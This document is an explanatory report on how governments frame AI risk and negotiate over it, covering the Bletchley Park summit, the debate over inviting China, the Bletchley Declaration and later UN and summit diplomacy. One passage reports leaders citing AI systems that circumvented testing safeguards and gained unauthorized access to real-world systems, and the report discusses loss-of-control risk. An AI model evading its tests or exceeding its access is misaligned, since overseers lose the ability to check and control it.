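# How national framings of AI risk shape international dialogue, from Bletchley Park to the United Nations

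## How states describe the risks of AI, and where they negotiate

Governments began to negotiate in earnest about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) in November 2023, when Britain gathered ministers, companies and researchers at Bletchley Park. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The United Nations took up the subject over the same years, and the United States and China have held their own talks. At the UN's annual debate in September 2026, 128 delegations spoke about AI, up from five in 2022, according to Bangladesh's foreign minister, who chaired the debate (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

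Some governments fear that the most capable AI systems will slip out of human control, others that a rival will get ahead, and others that their own country will have neither the computers nor a say in the rules. These concerns lead them to seek different remedies, and one state's remedy can look like a burden to another.

### What a frame is

Scholars of communication call such a way of describing an issue a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defined framing as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. He listed four functions of framing: defining a problem, identifying its cause, morally judging that cause and recommending a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which might present a civil war abroad as the problem, blame communist rebels, condemn their atheistic aggression and recommend American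 support for the other side. A text need not perform all four functions, and a single sentence can perform several.

The omissions in a frame can matter as much as its contents. Entman's evidence was an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. Seventy-two percent chose a certain outcome over a gamble when it was described as 200 people being saved, but only 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying.

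That result may not hold in diplomacy, because the subjects were individuals answering a survey question, while negotiators have instructions from their capitals and lawyers to read the drafts. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influences the audience. A government's wording is decent evidence of what it will ask for, but weaker evidence of what it believes or whom it will persuade.

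### Five frames

Most of what governments say about AI risk fits one of five frames, or a blend of them. The labels are an analyst's shorthand, and few diplomats would use them to describe themselves.

| Frame | Chief harm feared | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety | Severe harm from the most capable models, through misuse or loss of human control | Testing before release, independent evaluation, incident reports |
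| Security | Harm to the state, through military disadvantage, cyberattack, weapons or foreign dependence | Domestic capability, defences, secure supply chains |
| Development | Missing the economic and social gains of AI for want of computing power, skills and money | Investment, training, affordable access |
| Inclusion | A few states and companies write the rules and hold the technology | A voice for every state, shared technology |
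| Rights | Harm to persons, through discrimination, surveillance or loss of legal protection | Enforceable law, bans on some uses, someone to hold liable |

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of Finland and Norway gave one of the plainest statements of the frontier safety frame. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders pointed to AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. These proposals reflect a fear of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct them.

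People who share that fear can disagree about its cause. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, replied to the leaders that society is losing control of the companies, not the technology, as reported in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He therefore wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against computer intrusion now, and to threaten executives with prison, because a global agreement would take years.

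President Trump's preamble to *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House strategy of July 2025, is the clearest statement of the security frame. Computer Weekly quoted him calling it a "national security imperative" to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". He presents the danger as rivals exploiting the technology first, and the remedy as developing more American AI sooner. The plan accordingly lists removing "onerous regulation" near the top.

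States without leading AI companies see dependence on states that have them as a security risk. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can either adopt foreign systems, which the supplier's government may withhold, or limit adoption and risk falling behind permanently. The memo proposes that these countries pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build models together. The US government has already briefly suspended two models from the American company Anthropic that find and mitigate software vulnerabilities, and the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that this confirmed European fears of dependence.

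States that see AI mainly as a means of development tend to see adopting it too late as the main risk. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (2026), a study of African national AI strategies, found that every strategy stressed development and that risk generally came second. Nigeria ties AI to its goal of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and its vice president told the UN in September 2026 that "we refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

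The same governments often use the inclusion frame, but it concerns power more than prosperity. Brazil's President Lula told the July 2025 summit of BRICS (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members) that "artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few" (D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). AI computing power is concentrated in a few countries. The UN's scientific panel on AI later put the American share of computing power among the 500 largest AI supercomputers at roughly 75 percent and China's at 15 percent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The two frames call for different remedies. A country can address the development worry by accepting a foreign data centre and a training programme, and still have no part in writing the rules.

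Pure statements of the rights frame are harder to find among recent international texts. The Children First Declaration of November 2026 comes fairly close. France promoted it, and Germany, Egypt, South Africa and dozens of other countries signed it. President Macron said the signatories had agreed that no AI system should reach children without prior testing, assessment and authorization, according to UA.News' *UAE and dozens of countries sign AI safety declaration for children*. The declaration covers only children and does not address discrimination or surveillance of adults. Its remedy also resembles that of the frontier safety frame, though it is meant to protect children using chatbots. The signatories plan to have concrete results by 2045.

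### One release, five readings

When a company releases a powerful model with open weights, it publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it.

To an official with the frontier safety frame, releasing a model for download looks close to irreversible, because the company cannot recall the copies and users can train the safeguards away. In November 2026 several developers signed a Paris call for AI security and promised mechanisms to interrupt their systems (ABC Color, *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad*, 2026), but a developer cannot interrupt a model that others have already downloaded. Such an official would naturally want models tested before publication, and some models not published at all.

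When states treat AI as a security issue, their view of an open model depends heavily on which country it comes from. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model for free, which Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears* (2025) described as a challenge to American leadership. Six months later the Trump administration endorsed open models, provided they were based on "American values". It reasoned that such models could become global standards and so had "geostrategic" value, FedScoop (2025) reported. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) called the move a surprise. It is less surprising if the administration was worried about everyone building on a Chinese model rather than about openness itself. An official worried about cyberattacks would be more hesitant to endorse open models, since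 attackers can download the weights too.

A development minister would mostly see open models as a benefit. The American *2025 AI Action Plan* (Emerging Technology Observatory copy, 2025) supports this view, arguing that open models free start-ups from dependence on a single vendor and suit governments whose data is too sensitive to send to a vendor. But open models are of little use to a ministry that has no computers able to run them.

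For states that use the inclusion frame, open release is close to a policy programme. Cardoso (2025) reports in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* that BRICS leaders called in July 2025 for open-source AI, global sharing of technology and knowledge, and governance under UN leadership. Yet a company that releases a model openly still decides what to publish and when to stop, so open release gives others access to the technology but no power over those decisions.

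Under the rights frame, releasing a model openly has both benefits and risks. India's Prime Minister Modi argued at the 2025 Paris summit that open-source systems would bring more transparency, according to Aktuálně.cz's *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci*. Outside researchers can indeed examine an open model for bias. But a person harmed by an altered copy may find nobody to hold responsible, so those who use this frame call for a law that settles who is liable.

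So four of the five frames give officials some reason to welcome the release. This is probably one obstacle to any international limit on open weights, in addition to commercial interests.

### States mix frames and change them

No state describes AI risk in only one way. South Africa, for example, joined the BRICS statement of July 2025. Its president signed the Finnish-Norwegian call in September 2026, and the country signed the Children First Declaration two months later. These positions need not contradict each other. The leaders who signed the call also promised to strengthen oversight "without widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", which presumably made it easier for the presidents of South Africa and Kenya to sign. This clause is a small example of frame translation, which means restating a risk so that a state with a different frame has its own reason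 to act.

China's official doctrine combines frames. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes China's principle as balanced "development and safety". China's UN ambassador stated much the same principle to the Security Council in September 2026, but the English version in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* was "development and security". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an English reader can take a different frame from the same phrase depending on the translator.

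A country's framing of AI risk also changes with its government. In 2022, under President Biden, the White House science office published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights that dealt with algorithmic discrimination, data privacy and human alternatives to automated decisions. The action plan, published three years later, used the language of dominance. Ajey Lele, who compares the two documents in The Wire, notes that the blueprint was never binding, which made it easy to abandon.

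The word "security" can mean protection from misuse, which can be a reason to hold a dangerous model back, or advantage over other nations, which is a reason to get it into service quickly. Tanner and colleagues describe two documents Trump signed in June 2026 that differ in this way. On 2 June he signed an executive order mostly concerned with protection. It set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to a new frontier model before release, and it directed the Treasury to create a clearinghouse for finding and patching software flaws. On 5 June he signed a memorandum on AI in national security that is mostly concerned with advantage. It promotes adoption and orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

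### The forums

Of the three settings that matter most, the summit series is the loosest. The host government chooses the theme and the guest list. The summit's name has changed with its theme, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Switzerland will host the next one in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

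All 193 UN members sit in the General Assembly, each with one vote. Much of its work starts in committees, and AI can come up in several of them. The First Committee handles disarmament and international security, the Second economic and financial questions, and the Third social and human rights questions. Sponsors of a draft resolution therefore partly choose how AI is framed when they choose a committee, though they can also take the draft straight to the full Assembly.

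The 15-member Security Council is responsible for international peace and security. This encourages speakers to focus on weapons and escalation, but they sometimes raise other risks. In a September 2025 Council debate, Britain's deputy prime minister warned of miscalculation in armed conflict, while Somalia's president warned of "digital colonialism", according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*.

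Smaller groups such as the G7 and BRICS issue texts as well, and these are often sharper because fewer parties have to agree.

### What the texts bind states to

A summit declaration is a political promise that no court can enforce, though a government that breaks it may suffer some embarrassment. Governments can also decline to sign. At Paris in 2025, 58 countries signed the declaration but the United States and Britain did not, as The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported. Appeals such as the Finnish-Norwegian one are weaker still. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that this appeal creates no agency and names no technical thresholds. The French presidency's communiqué on the Paris call of November 2026 gives no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

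A ministerial statement has no more legal force than a leaders' declaration, but it tends to be more detailed. Ministers speak for their departments, so they usually write about work programmes rather than the principles that leaders set out. The Seoul summit produced one of each.

The legal force of a UN resolution depends on which body adopts it. Under the UN Charter, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations to member states, but the Assembly can also create bodies and spend money within the UN. Resolution 79/325, for example, set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a recurring meeting open to all member states. The Security Council can take decisions that every UN member must carry out. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States, so China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, can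 each block a binding measure alone. Otherwise, states take on legal duties only by ratifying a treaty.

The Assembly adopts many texts by consensus, which means that no delegation disliked the text enough to ask for a vote. Delegations with reservations can put them on record afterwards. If a delegation does ask for a vote, the text normally needs a majority of those voting, or two thirds on questions that the Charter treats as important. Summits usually don't hold votes, so a government that objects can hold out until the others change the draft, or it can decline to sign.

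Drafters who want every state to agree often choose wording that each side can interpret its own way, which diplomats call constructive ambiguity. Lele argues that such consensus largely results from positions settled before the talks begin. If he is right, a consensus text mainly records how far those positions already overlapped. An outsider can learn more from a vote, since it leaves a public list of who objected. But a majority in the Assembly can outvote the United States or China without getting either to do anything.

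## The decision to invite China to Bletchley Park

The British government invited China to the first AI summit after months of hesitation and over the objections of at least one close ally. Both sides of the debate cited security. Ministers thought the British public would be less safe if China did not attend, while critics saw China's presence as the danger.

### From an open question to an invitation

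Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the summit in June 2023 during a visit to the United States. On 10 August his government appointed two special representatives to prepare it. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) noted that the date, the guest list and China's participation were still undecided.

Japan seems to have objected most firmly. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Japan's Nikkei cited Japanese and British government sources as saying that Tokyo had told London it would not support inviting China to the summit. Huw Roberts, writing in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*, also counted Japan among the detractors. Air Street Press, an investor's blog, reported that the United States and the European Union objected too, but this is less certain because the blog was relaying an earlier press report. The blog also said that Britain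 had at first suggested inviting only "like-minded" governments. China Daily, another Chinese state newspaper, mocked the "flip-flopping" and blamed it on pressure from Washington and from British politics.

James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, announced the invitation on 19 September. LBC's *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported that police had recently arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The government was accusing Chinese intelligence of having employed him. Cleverly argued that Britain could not keep its public safe from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech". MI5, the domestic security service, later warned that suspected Chinese spies had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain. An opinion article in the South China Morning Post that favoured including China cited this figure.

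In late October Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to ask him to reconsider the invitation. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) reported that she wanted Britain to work with its allies instead, and that others in the Conservative Party shared her objection. In her letter, quoted in *UK insists on inviting China to AI get-together* (2023), she described Beijing's use of AI as a means of state control.

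Sunak (2023) stood by the invitation in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, saying at the Royal Society on 26 October that there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" all the leading AI powers. He conceded that inviting China might not have been the easy choice. His deputy, Oliver Dowden, said the same day that China had accepted, but that ministers would "wait and see who actually turns up", according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden*. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, answered Truss more directly, saying in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that the talks would cover safety but not innovation, which Britain would share only with allies.

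### Two days with different guest lists

Britain compromised by dividing the summit. On 1 November Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at the opening session and shared the stage with the American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. That day China joined 27 other countries and the EU in the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on the risks of the most capable models. On 2 November Sunak chaired a smaller meeting of what Britain called "like-minded senior representatives", including the US vice president and the president of the European Commission.

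Britain did not list Wu among the participants on the second day, and he was missing from the handshakes and the group photograph. Journalists assumed that Britain had excluded China. But on 3 November China's science ministry said that Wu had been in the room (Reuters, *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023).

Nobody has fully explained this. Dowden had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. Reuters reported that Wu was junior to the others present, so protocol may have played a part. China also did not back the agreement on testing AI models reached on the second day, and its ministry declined to say why. Britain may simply have wanted to show governments in agreement.

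The guest list was, in effect, ambiguous enough to suit both governments. Sunak could tell his critics that one day was for allies, and Beijing could say it had attended at the highest level available. The Chinese ministry ended the ambiguity after about a day. Sunak still claimed success, telling reporters that some had opposed inviting China, others had said it would never agree to anything, and "Both were wrong."

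The invitation bound neither government to anything, and China joined some parts of the summit but not others. Wu attended on both days but spoke publicly on only one. China signed the declaration, a political commitment to a description of the problem, but stayed out of the testing agreement, which would have committed it to a particular remedy. Other guests also took part in different ways. Singapore's prime minister planned to join by video on the second day, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong's Participation in the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Companies and research institutes attended, but only governments signed the declaration.

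### Wu's speech and the Global AI Governance Initiative

In his speech, Wu presented a programme that his government had published two weeks earlier. He told the summit that countries "regardless of their size and scale have equal rights to develop and use AI", as Coulter, Sandle and James reported for Reuters. He offered more dialogue on AI safety and called for sharing AI knowledge and open-sourcing the technology. He also proposed a testing and assessment system, according to RTHK's *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023).

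The programme was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping had announced on 18 October at the Belt and Road Forum, a meeting of countries linked to China's overseas infrastructure projects. Five days later, China's UN ambassador sent it to the secretary-general and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang, 2023, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*). By the time Wu arrived at Bletchley Park, Beijing had already put its position before a much larger body.

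The published text, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), acknowledges "unpredictable risks" and asks countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. It combines several frames:

- On frontier safety, China wanted a testing system based on levels of risk, with different requirements for each level.
- On development, it wanted AI knowledge shared, open-source release and no country left behind.
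- On inclusion, it supported discussing an international institution for AI within the UN. It also claimed equal rights for every country whatever its "size, strength or social system".

IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quoted the initiative's sharpest sentence, in which China opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI". This was probably aimed more directly at American export controls, though it could also describe a summit for like-minded governments. On 17 October, the day before Xi announced the initiative, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on selling advanced AI chips to China. Bill Drexel, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall (2023), in *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, that the line in Wu's speech about every nation's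 right to AI also alluded to the chip controls.

A minister from a poorer country could therefore hear Wu's claim of equal rights as a promise of access, while an American official could hear it as a demand to lift sanctions. China also had a commercial reason to defend open release. Drexel pointed out that China benefited from openly released models while some in the West were growing wary of them.

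China did not back the testing agreement on the summit's second day, even though it had asked for testing based on level of risk in its own Initiative and Wu had asked for a testing system the day before. The ministry gave no reason. Beijing most likely objected to who would run the tests, or to joining a scheme that a group of American allies had drawn up, but this is a guess.

### The case for a seat

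The argument that Sunak and Cleverly made has four premises:

1. Advanced AI can cause severe harm across borders.
2. A country that develops leading models can cause or permit that harm whatever other countries agree.
3. China is such a country.
4. Inviting China makes it more likely to help manage the risk.

If all four are true, a summit without China leaves everyone else less safe.

Few people disputed that the harm could cross borders, and Truss's objection did not depend on denying it. Wu's support for open release strengthens the point, because anyone in Britain can download a model published by a Chinese company. The second premise is also hard to deny, since a British rule on testing does nothing about a model trained in Hangzhou.

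In 2023, China's status as a leading AI developer was less certain than Cleverly suggested. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told Henshall that China was one of the two major players, but that Baidu's chatbot lagged behind ChatGPT and sometimes did worse even in Chinese. A year later, Wasil and Durgin still found most Chinese language models well behind, though one could match GPT-4 under certain conditions (*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). DeepSeek's release in January 2025 removed most of the doubt and showed that ministers had been right.

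The premise that an invitation changes behaviour is weak. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) offers the best evidence for it, reporting that concern about catastrophic risk had grown in China's AI community since Bletchley and that Chinese leaders repeatedly praised the summit. But the summit did not create these worries, which Chinese experts had already expressed. Andrew Yao, one of the country's most famous computer scientists, co-signed a call for tighter regulation of advanced AI a week before the summit opened, and Wasil and Durgin quote a Chinese security researcher warning in 2020 of autonomous systems that fight humans. The summit may have made such views safer to voice in Beijing.

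China's later participation was mixed. It attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign its declaration, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed safety commitments for developers. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* suggests that Beijing may have been reluctant to join rules it saw as Western-centric, and that it probably approved Zhipu's signature as a trial balloon. China also stayed out of the network of national AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others agreed to form that year. Washington and Beijing have since discussed narrower risks directly.

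The record gives much stronger support to the claim that China matters than to the claim that a seat at a summit would draw it into joint management. Sunak's wording was more careful than Cleverly's, because he said only that a serious strategy requires "at least trying". That is a good reason to invite a rival if the attempt has little downside, which his opponents disputed.

### The case against

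Opponents of the invitation assumed that attendance gives a government status, a chance to learn what others know, and influence over the rules. They also saw China as a rival that wanted AI for purposes hostile to the hosts and would not keep its word, so the hosts would get nothing in return. Air Street Press was the most blunt, describing China as a hostile government with a record of subverting international institutions. It added that the democracies had yet to agree among themselves.

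*What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes more practical drawbacks. Inviting China might make other states less enthusiastic and lead to more disagreement among participants, and some subjects would be hard to discuss freely. The paper suggests that smaller side meetings could reduce these problems. The second day of Britain's summit was more or less such a meeting, except that Wu attended.

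China did gain some status at the summit. A Chinese vice-minister shared a stage with an American cabinet member, and Xinhua's *China calls for global cooperation at AI safety summit* (2023) reported that the Chinese delegation promoted the Initiative there. Britain limited the gain by keeping Wu out of the photograph, and Xi had already launched the Initiative at his own forum without British help.

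The fear about spying is harder to test because successful spying usually stays secret. But Sunak had published the government's analysis of AI risk a week before the summit, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies, so China could read much of what Britain knew without attending. Berry's promise to keep innovation off the agenda would have further limited what China could learn, if delegates also kept to it in informal conversations.

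The feared lack of enthusiasm mostly did not occur. Britain struggled to secure leaders, and the Institute for Government (2023) noted that Vice President Kamala Harris confirmed only on 26 October. But she and the European Commission's president both attended, and Japan took part despite its objections.

The remaining objection was that China was acting in bad faith. Bletchley was a poor test of this because the declaration contained hardly anything that a government could be shown to have broken, but sceptics could point to China's conduct elsewhere. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of computer vision for surveillance at home is hard to reconcile with values it has endorsed in international agreements. Drexel said American diplomats often complain that China puts its contest with the United States ahead of shared problems such as climate change and space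 debris. He also suggested that talking about safety might give China time to catch up.

However, China's refusal to back the testing agreement is mild evidence that it does not sign every agreement it is offered. A government that planned to ignore its promises would have lost little by signing and would have been seen to take part. Robert Trager, of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, made a broader reply in the same article, that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1968 to stop the spread of nuclear weapons despite terrible relations. The comparison is limited because both superpowers already had the weapons and wanted to keep others from getting them, whereas in 2023 China was behind in AI and wanted to catch up.

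On balance, the invitation looks defensible, mainly because the harms its opponents predicted were mostly small or never became visible. They were right, however, that it would not achieve much.

### The other guests

The argument over China drew attention away from the rest of the guest list. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives, said in early October that about 100 people would attend, divided roughly among ministers, company heads, academics and civil society. He cited the small venue and the wish for a focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023). Sunak came closest to naming a criterion for choosing states when he said in his October speech that Britain was bringing together "the countries most advanced in using" AI.

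That criterion favours rich countries. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, KOMORI Takuo's Participation* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 27 governments besides the host. Three of the UN's 54 African members attended (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda), and Brazil was the only Latin American country. Europe had nine seats, counting Britain but not Turkey. The list covers only governments that attended, and others may have declined invitations, but with so few places the selection probably explains most of the imbalance.

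The government presented the same list as broad, telling the UK Parliament in a ministerial statement that the 28 signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. That is plausible, since they included China, India, the United States and Indonesia. But they made up only about one in seven UN members, so the summit looks exclusive when measured by the number of states. A government that uses the inclusion frame will use that measure, because a large neighbour's presence gives it no say of its own.

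The published list had 40 industry and related organisations, more than the number of governments, and half of these organisations had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). British critics focused on this part of the list. The Institute for Government reported complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". The two complaints were connected, because experts on present harms such as discrimination had less reason to expect an invitation to a meeting about future models. Civil society was also represented, however. The confirmed attendees in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) included the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

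At the summit, China's delegation called for more representation for developing countries in AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Beijing gave up nothing by making this demand, since Britain had drawn up the guest list, and the demand appealed to the many governments that had not attended.

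## Bletchley Park, November 2023: a declaration on frontier risk

Britain limited the summit's subject as tightly as its guest list. Delegates came to discuss "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day. The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* explained that in 2023 these were mostly the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. Britain chose to focus on two dangers from such models: misuse, for instance to get help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and loss of control.

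### Why Britain chose the frontier

In the spring of 2023 the same government still treated AI mainly as a source of growth. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes a March white paper in which ministers called it premature to regulate the large models behind chatbots. A new £100 million taskforce was meant to give Britain its own AI capability and speed up adoption. In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, discussed the severity of existential risk and argued that Britain could lead a summit. That month all three also signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In June Sunak announced the summit and redirected the taskforce towards safety.

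The people who pressed the frontier agenda on Sunak ran the companies it concerned, a point critics emphasized. But Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had just left Google to speak freely, signed the same statement.

The agenda also suited a government that wanted little regulation. Only a few companies can afford the computing power for the most capable models, so a government can focus on them and leave the rest of the industry alone. Sunak quoted the extinction statement in his October speech, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He argued that even if the harm was unlikely, it would be so serious that leaders had to act when the developers themselves were warning of it.

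The UK government's scope document excluded misinformation, discrimination and mass automation from the summit. The government considered national governments and existing international processes better placed to handle these, and pointed to work at the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI, the Council of Europe and the G7. The summit also spent little time on military AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Governments concerned mainly with rights or with a rival's military would therefore have found little on the agenda.

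### What the declaration asks of its signatories

The declaration that 28 countries and the EU agreed on 1 November covers more ground than the summit did. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) mentions housing, justice, clean energy and biodiversity before it turns to frontier models in the fourth paragraph. Most of the frames have their own passage, but the signatories promise much more under some than under others.

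| Passage | Frame | What signatories undertake |
|---|---|---|
| "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Frontier safety | To cooperate more, study the risks and "as appropriate act" |
| A "particularly strong responsibility" of frontier developers for safety, including testing | Frontier safety | To encourage openness about plans for handling dangerous capabilities |
| Human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and data protection | Rights | Nothing specific; they affirm that these matters are urgent |
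| AI capacity-building in developing countries | Development | Nothing specific; they welcome policies that could help |
| "Pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation | Development | To consider its importance |
| An "inclusive global dialogue" | Inclusion | To keep talking, and to bring more countries into work on frontier risk |

The security frame is nearly absent from the Bletchley Declaration. It lists cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of special concern but does not mention armies, export controls or dependence on foreign suppliers.

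The declaration's passage on frontier risk is more cautious than its best-known phrase suggests. Signatories agree that there is "potential" for catastrophic harm and that substantial risks "may" arise. Instead of "loss of control", the term in Britain's scope document, the declaration uses "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", where alignment means that a system pursues what people want it to. This wording arguably also covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction, so a government that thought runaway AI was science fiction could still sign.

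On rights, the signatories recognise a long list of matters that need "to be addressed" and call all of them critically important, but they do not say who should address them. The list includes "regulation" and "safety" alongside privacy and ethics, so it reads like a collection of everyone's requests. The signatories call these issues urgent, but they call understanding frontier risk "especially urgent", and the two-point agenda near the end of the declaration deals only with frontier risk. China could accept the words "human rights" without conceding much, since no sentence applies them to a particular practice such as surveillance.

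The declaration's passages on development and inclusion are friendly in tone but have little substance. The declaration leaves out China's claim of equal rights to AI and its idea of a new UN institution. It mentions the UN only as part of the name of the Sustainable Development Goals, and otherwise refers to "existing international fora" without naming any. That phrase could mean the UN to an official in Beijing and the G7 to one in Washington.

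The strongest verb in the declaration is "resolve", which the signatories use four times, for cooperation, dialogue and research, but never for changing their own laws. On national policy, they agree to build "risk-based policies" while recognising that approaches may differ with national circumstances. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* called the declaration a statement of intent, which seems right. New Zealand joined in October 2024 and would not have had to amend any law to comply.

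### Harris offers another definition of safety

Britain had conceded in its scope document that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. Vice President Kamala Harris offered one in a speech at the American embassy in London on the afternoon of the summit's first day. In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) said that safety had to cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. She described an older patient who loses his health cover because of a faulty algorithm, a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, and a young father imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She asked whether such harms were not existential for the people who suffered them.

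This is partly a play on words, since "existential risk" normally means a threat to humanity's survival. But she had a fair point that the people who suffer these harms would call them safety problems, and a summit about safety had set most of them aside.

She also described the extreme risks differently from Britain. She named AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, both forms of misuse, but did not mention AI systems escaping human control. Sunak had raised that possibility six days earlier, though he called it extremely unlikely.

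Harris was also more willing to use the law. On 30 October, President Biden had signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Harris called AI companies' voluntary promises an initial step and asked for legislation, arguing that without regulation some companies put profit before the public. She said the administration intended its domestic policies to "serve as a model for global policy". The US government had a better chance of achieving this than the British government, since most of the leading developers were American.

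Harris also announced a US AI Safety Institute, which would write standards for testing models. Bloomberg's *Kamala Harris Will Lay Out AI Strategy in London Speech* (2023) reported that it would sit inside the Commerce Department. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that its work would include applying an existing framework for managing AI risk from NIST, the federal standards agency. Sunak had promised the "world's first" such institute on 26 October, but before Britain launched it on 2 November, Harris said that the United States had established one.

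The American government had used one word to cover both the rights frame and the frontier safety frame, while Britain had separated them. This difference did not seriously divide the two governments. Harris attended the summit the next day, the United States backed the testing agreement, and the two institutes agreed to work together.

### The objection from civil society

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and experts, including Amnesty International and the main American and European trade union federations, told Sunak in an open letter that the event was a "missed opportunity". They wrote that millions of people were already being harmed, by "being fired from your job by algorithm" or unfairly profiled for a loan. They also objected that the corporations building frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and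 a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing future risks.

Some summit participants agreed. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* put the dissatisfied at about one in ten. In a statement published as AI Now Institute's *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, attendees asked governments to enforce existing laws first and then to legislate for independent testing, liability and sanctions. They also said that companies must not "mark their own homework". Sunak had used the same phrase in his October speech to argue that government experts should test models with the companies' cooperation, but the attendees wanted a law to compel that cooperation.

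The UK government does not seem to have answered the letter point by point, but it had already given most of its reply in the scope document. It said that it did not mean to minimise wider harms, that other forums were handling them, and that the meeting had to be small for two days of talks to be useful. It had also held a roundtable with civil society groups and four official events with partners such as the Royal Society.

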